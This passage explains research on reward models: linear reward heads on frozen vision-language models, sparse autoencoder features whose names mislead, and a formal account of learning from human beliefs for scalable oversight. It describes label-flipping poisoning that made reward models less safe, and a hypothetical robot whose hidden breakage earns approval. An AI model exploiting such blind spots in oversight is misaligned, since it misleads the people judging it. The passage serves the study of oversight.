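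Even with good features, learning the right weights requires suitable data. Li and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models without any human preference labels. They took captions from the web, changed a detail in each, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and trained the head to score the original higher. They used labelled data only to choose the layer. With the largest model, the head was correct on 72.4% of the comparisons in the VL-RewardBench benchmark, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

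They then trained one head on altered captions whose changes an image-matching program easily detected, and another on those whose changes it barely detected.

| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy on one benchmark | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| Spotting made-up details | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Judging reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

Someone choosing between them by overall accuracy would see no difference, although they are different rewards computed from the same features.

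A head's benchmark accuracy also did not predict how much it helped with best-of-N selection. The head that helped most with captions was trained on the model's own outputs, which simple programs had marked as right or wrong. It reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points, yet it was correct on only 61.5% of VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two heads trained on altered captions. The caption test somewhat favours this head, because its training labels came from the same measure of absent objects. Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model should be tested on the outputs it will have to choose between.

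A feature's name can also mislead people. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on mathematical reasoning that had received high or low rewards. Some of its features separated the two groups cleanly, but they mostly tracked whether the model had finished, so calling them features for good reasoning would have been misleading. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. A classifier given only the solution's length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one 70% of the time.

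Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked their features more directly in *SAFER*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a reward model for safety and looked for features that were much more active in either the preferred or the rejected answers. GPT-4o rated how relevant each feature was to safety, and its ratings matched people's exactly for over 80% of a sample. The researchers kept 32 features and added them up, with a weight of +1 for those more active in preferred answers and −1 for the rest.

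This score is linear in a short list of named features, and it measures something real. When Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring comparisons, reward models trained on the altered data became much less safe, while their ability to judge ordinary chat hardly changed. But the features' names can be imprecise. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as registering content that promotes harm, yet the feature was more active in the preferred answers and so counts in favour of safety. This may be because a good refusal often names the harm it refuses to help with.

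### Features for what a person believes

People judge what they think happened, so even a probe that predicted their judgments perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Leon Lang and Patrick Forré worked out when a learner could correct for these mistakes.

Suppose the delivery robot drops a sealed box, breaking the vase inside, and delivers it on time. The owner believes the vase is intact and approves. If a learning algorithm is given the vase's true condition but not the owner's belief about it, it will infer that the owner doesn't mind broken vases.

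Let f(ξ) be the features that a run ξ really has, in the owner's own terms, and b(ξ) the features that the owner believes it has. If the owner's weights are v, the owner's judgment is v·b(ξ), but what the owner wants is a high v·f(ξ). The learner has its own features, f′(ξ) for what happened and b′(ξ) for what the owner believes. Lang and Forré say that the learner's features cover the owner's if a single linear map M translates both:

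f(ξ) = M f′(ξ) and b(ξ) = M b′(ξ), for every run ξ.

Substituting the second equation into the owner's judgment gives

v·b(ξ) = v·M b′(ξ) = (Mᵀv)·b′(ξ).

So the weights w = Mᵀv on the learner's features explain all the owner's judgments. Applying the same weights to f′ instead of b′ gives v·f(ξ), the reward the owner wants. The learner doesn't need to be given M or v, or told which of its features correspond to the owner's. It can fit w to the judgments using what the owner believed, and then score runs using what really happened.

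Covering isn't enough, because other weights may explain the judgments equally well. Any two weight vectors that agree about everything the owner might believe must also agree about everything that might happen. This requirement fails if the owner believes in every run that the parcel arrived intact, because the judgments then contain no information about the weight on breakage. Adding features makes covering easier but makes this second requirement harder to meet, since the judgments must determine more weights.

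Covering is a precise version of the second and third conditions for a rescue. A learner with only *fast* and *fragile* can't cover an owner who thinks in terms of danger to the cargo, because no linear map turns those two features into their product. The learner can cover the owner if it also has the product, even if it has thousands of irrelevant features, as a language model would.

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of large models, and they cite the evidence for linear representations as a reason for hope. They present this as an untested direction for research. Testing whether the same map works for both a person's belief about an answer and the truth would require cases where the two differ and both are recorded. Ordinary preference data record only which answer the person chose.
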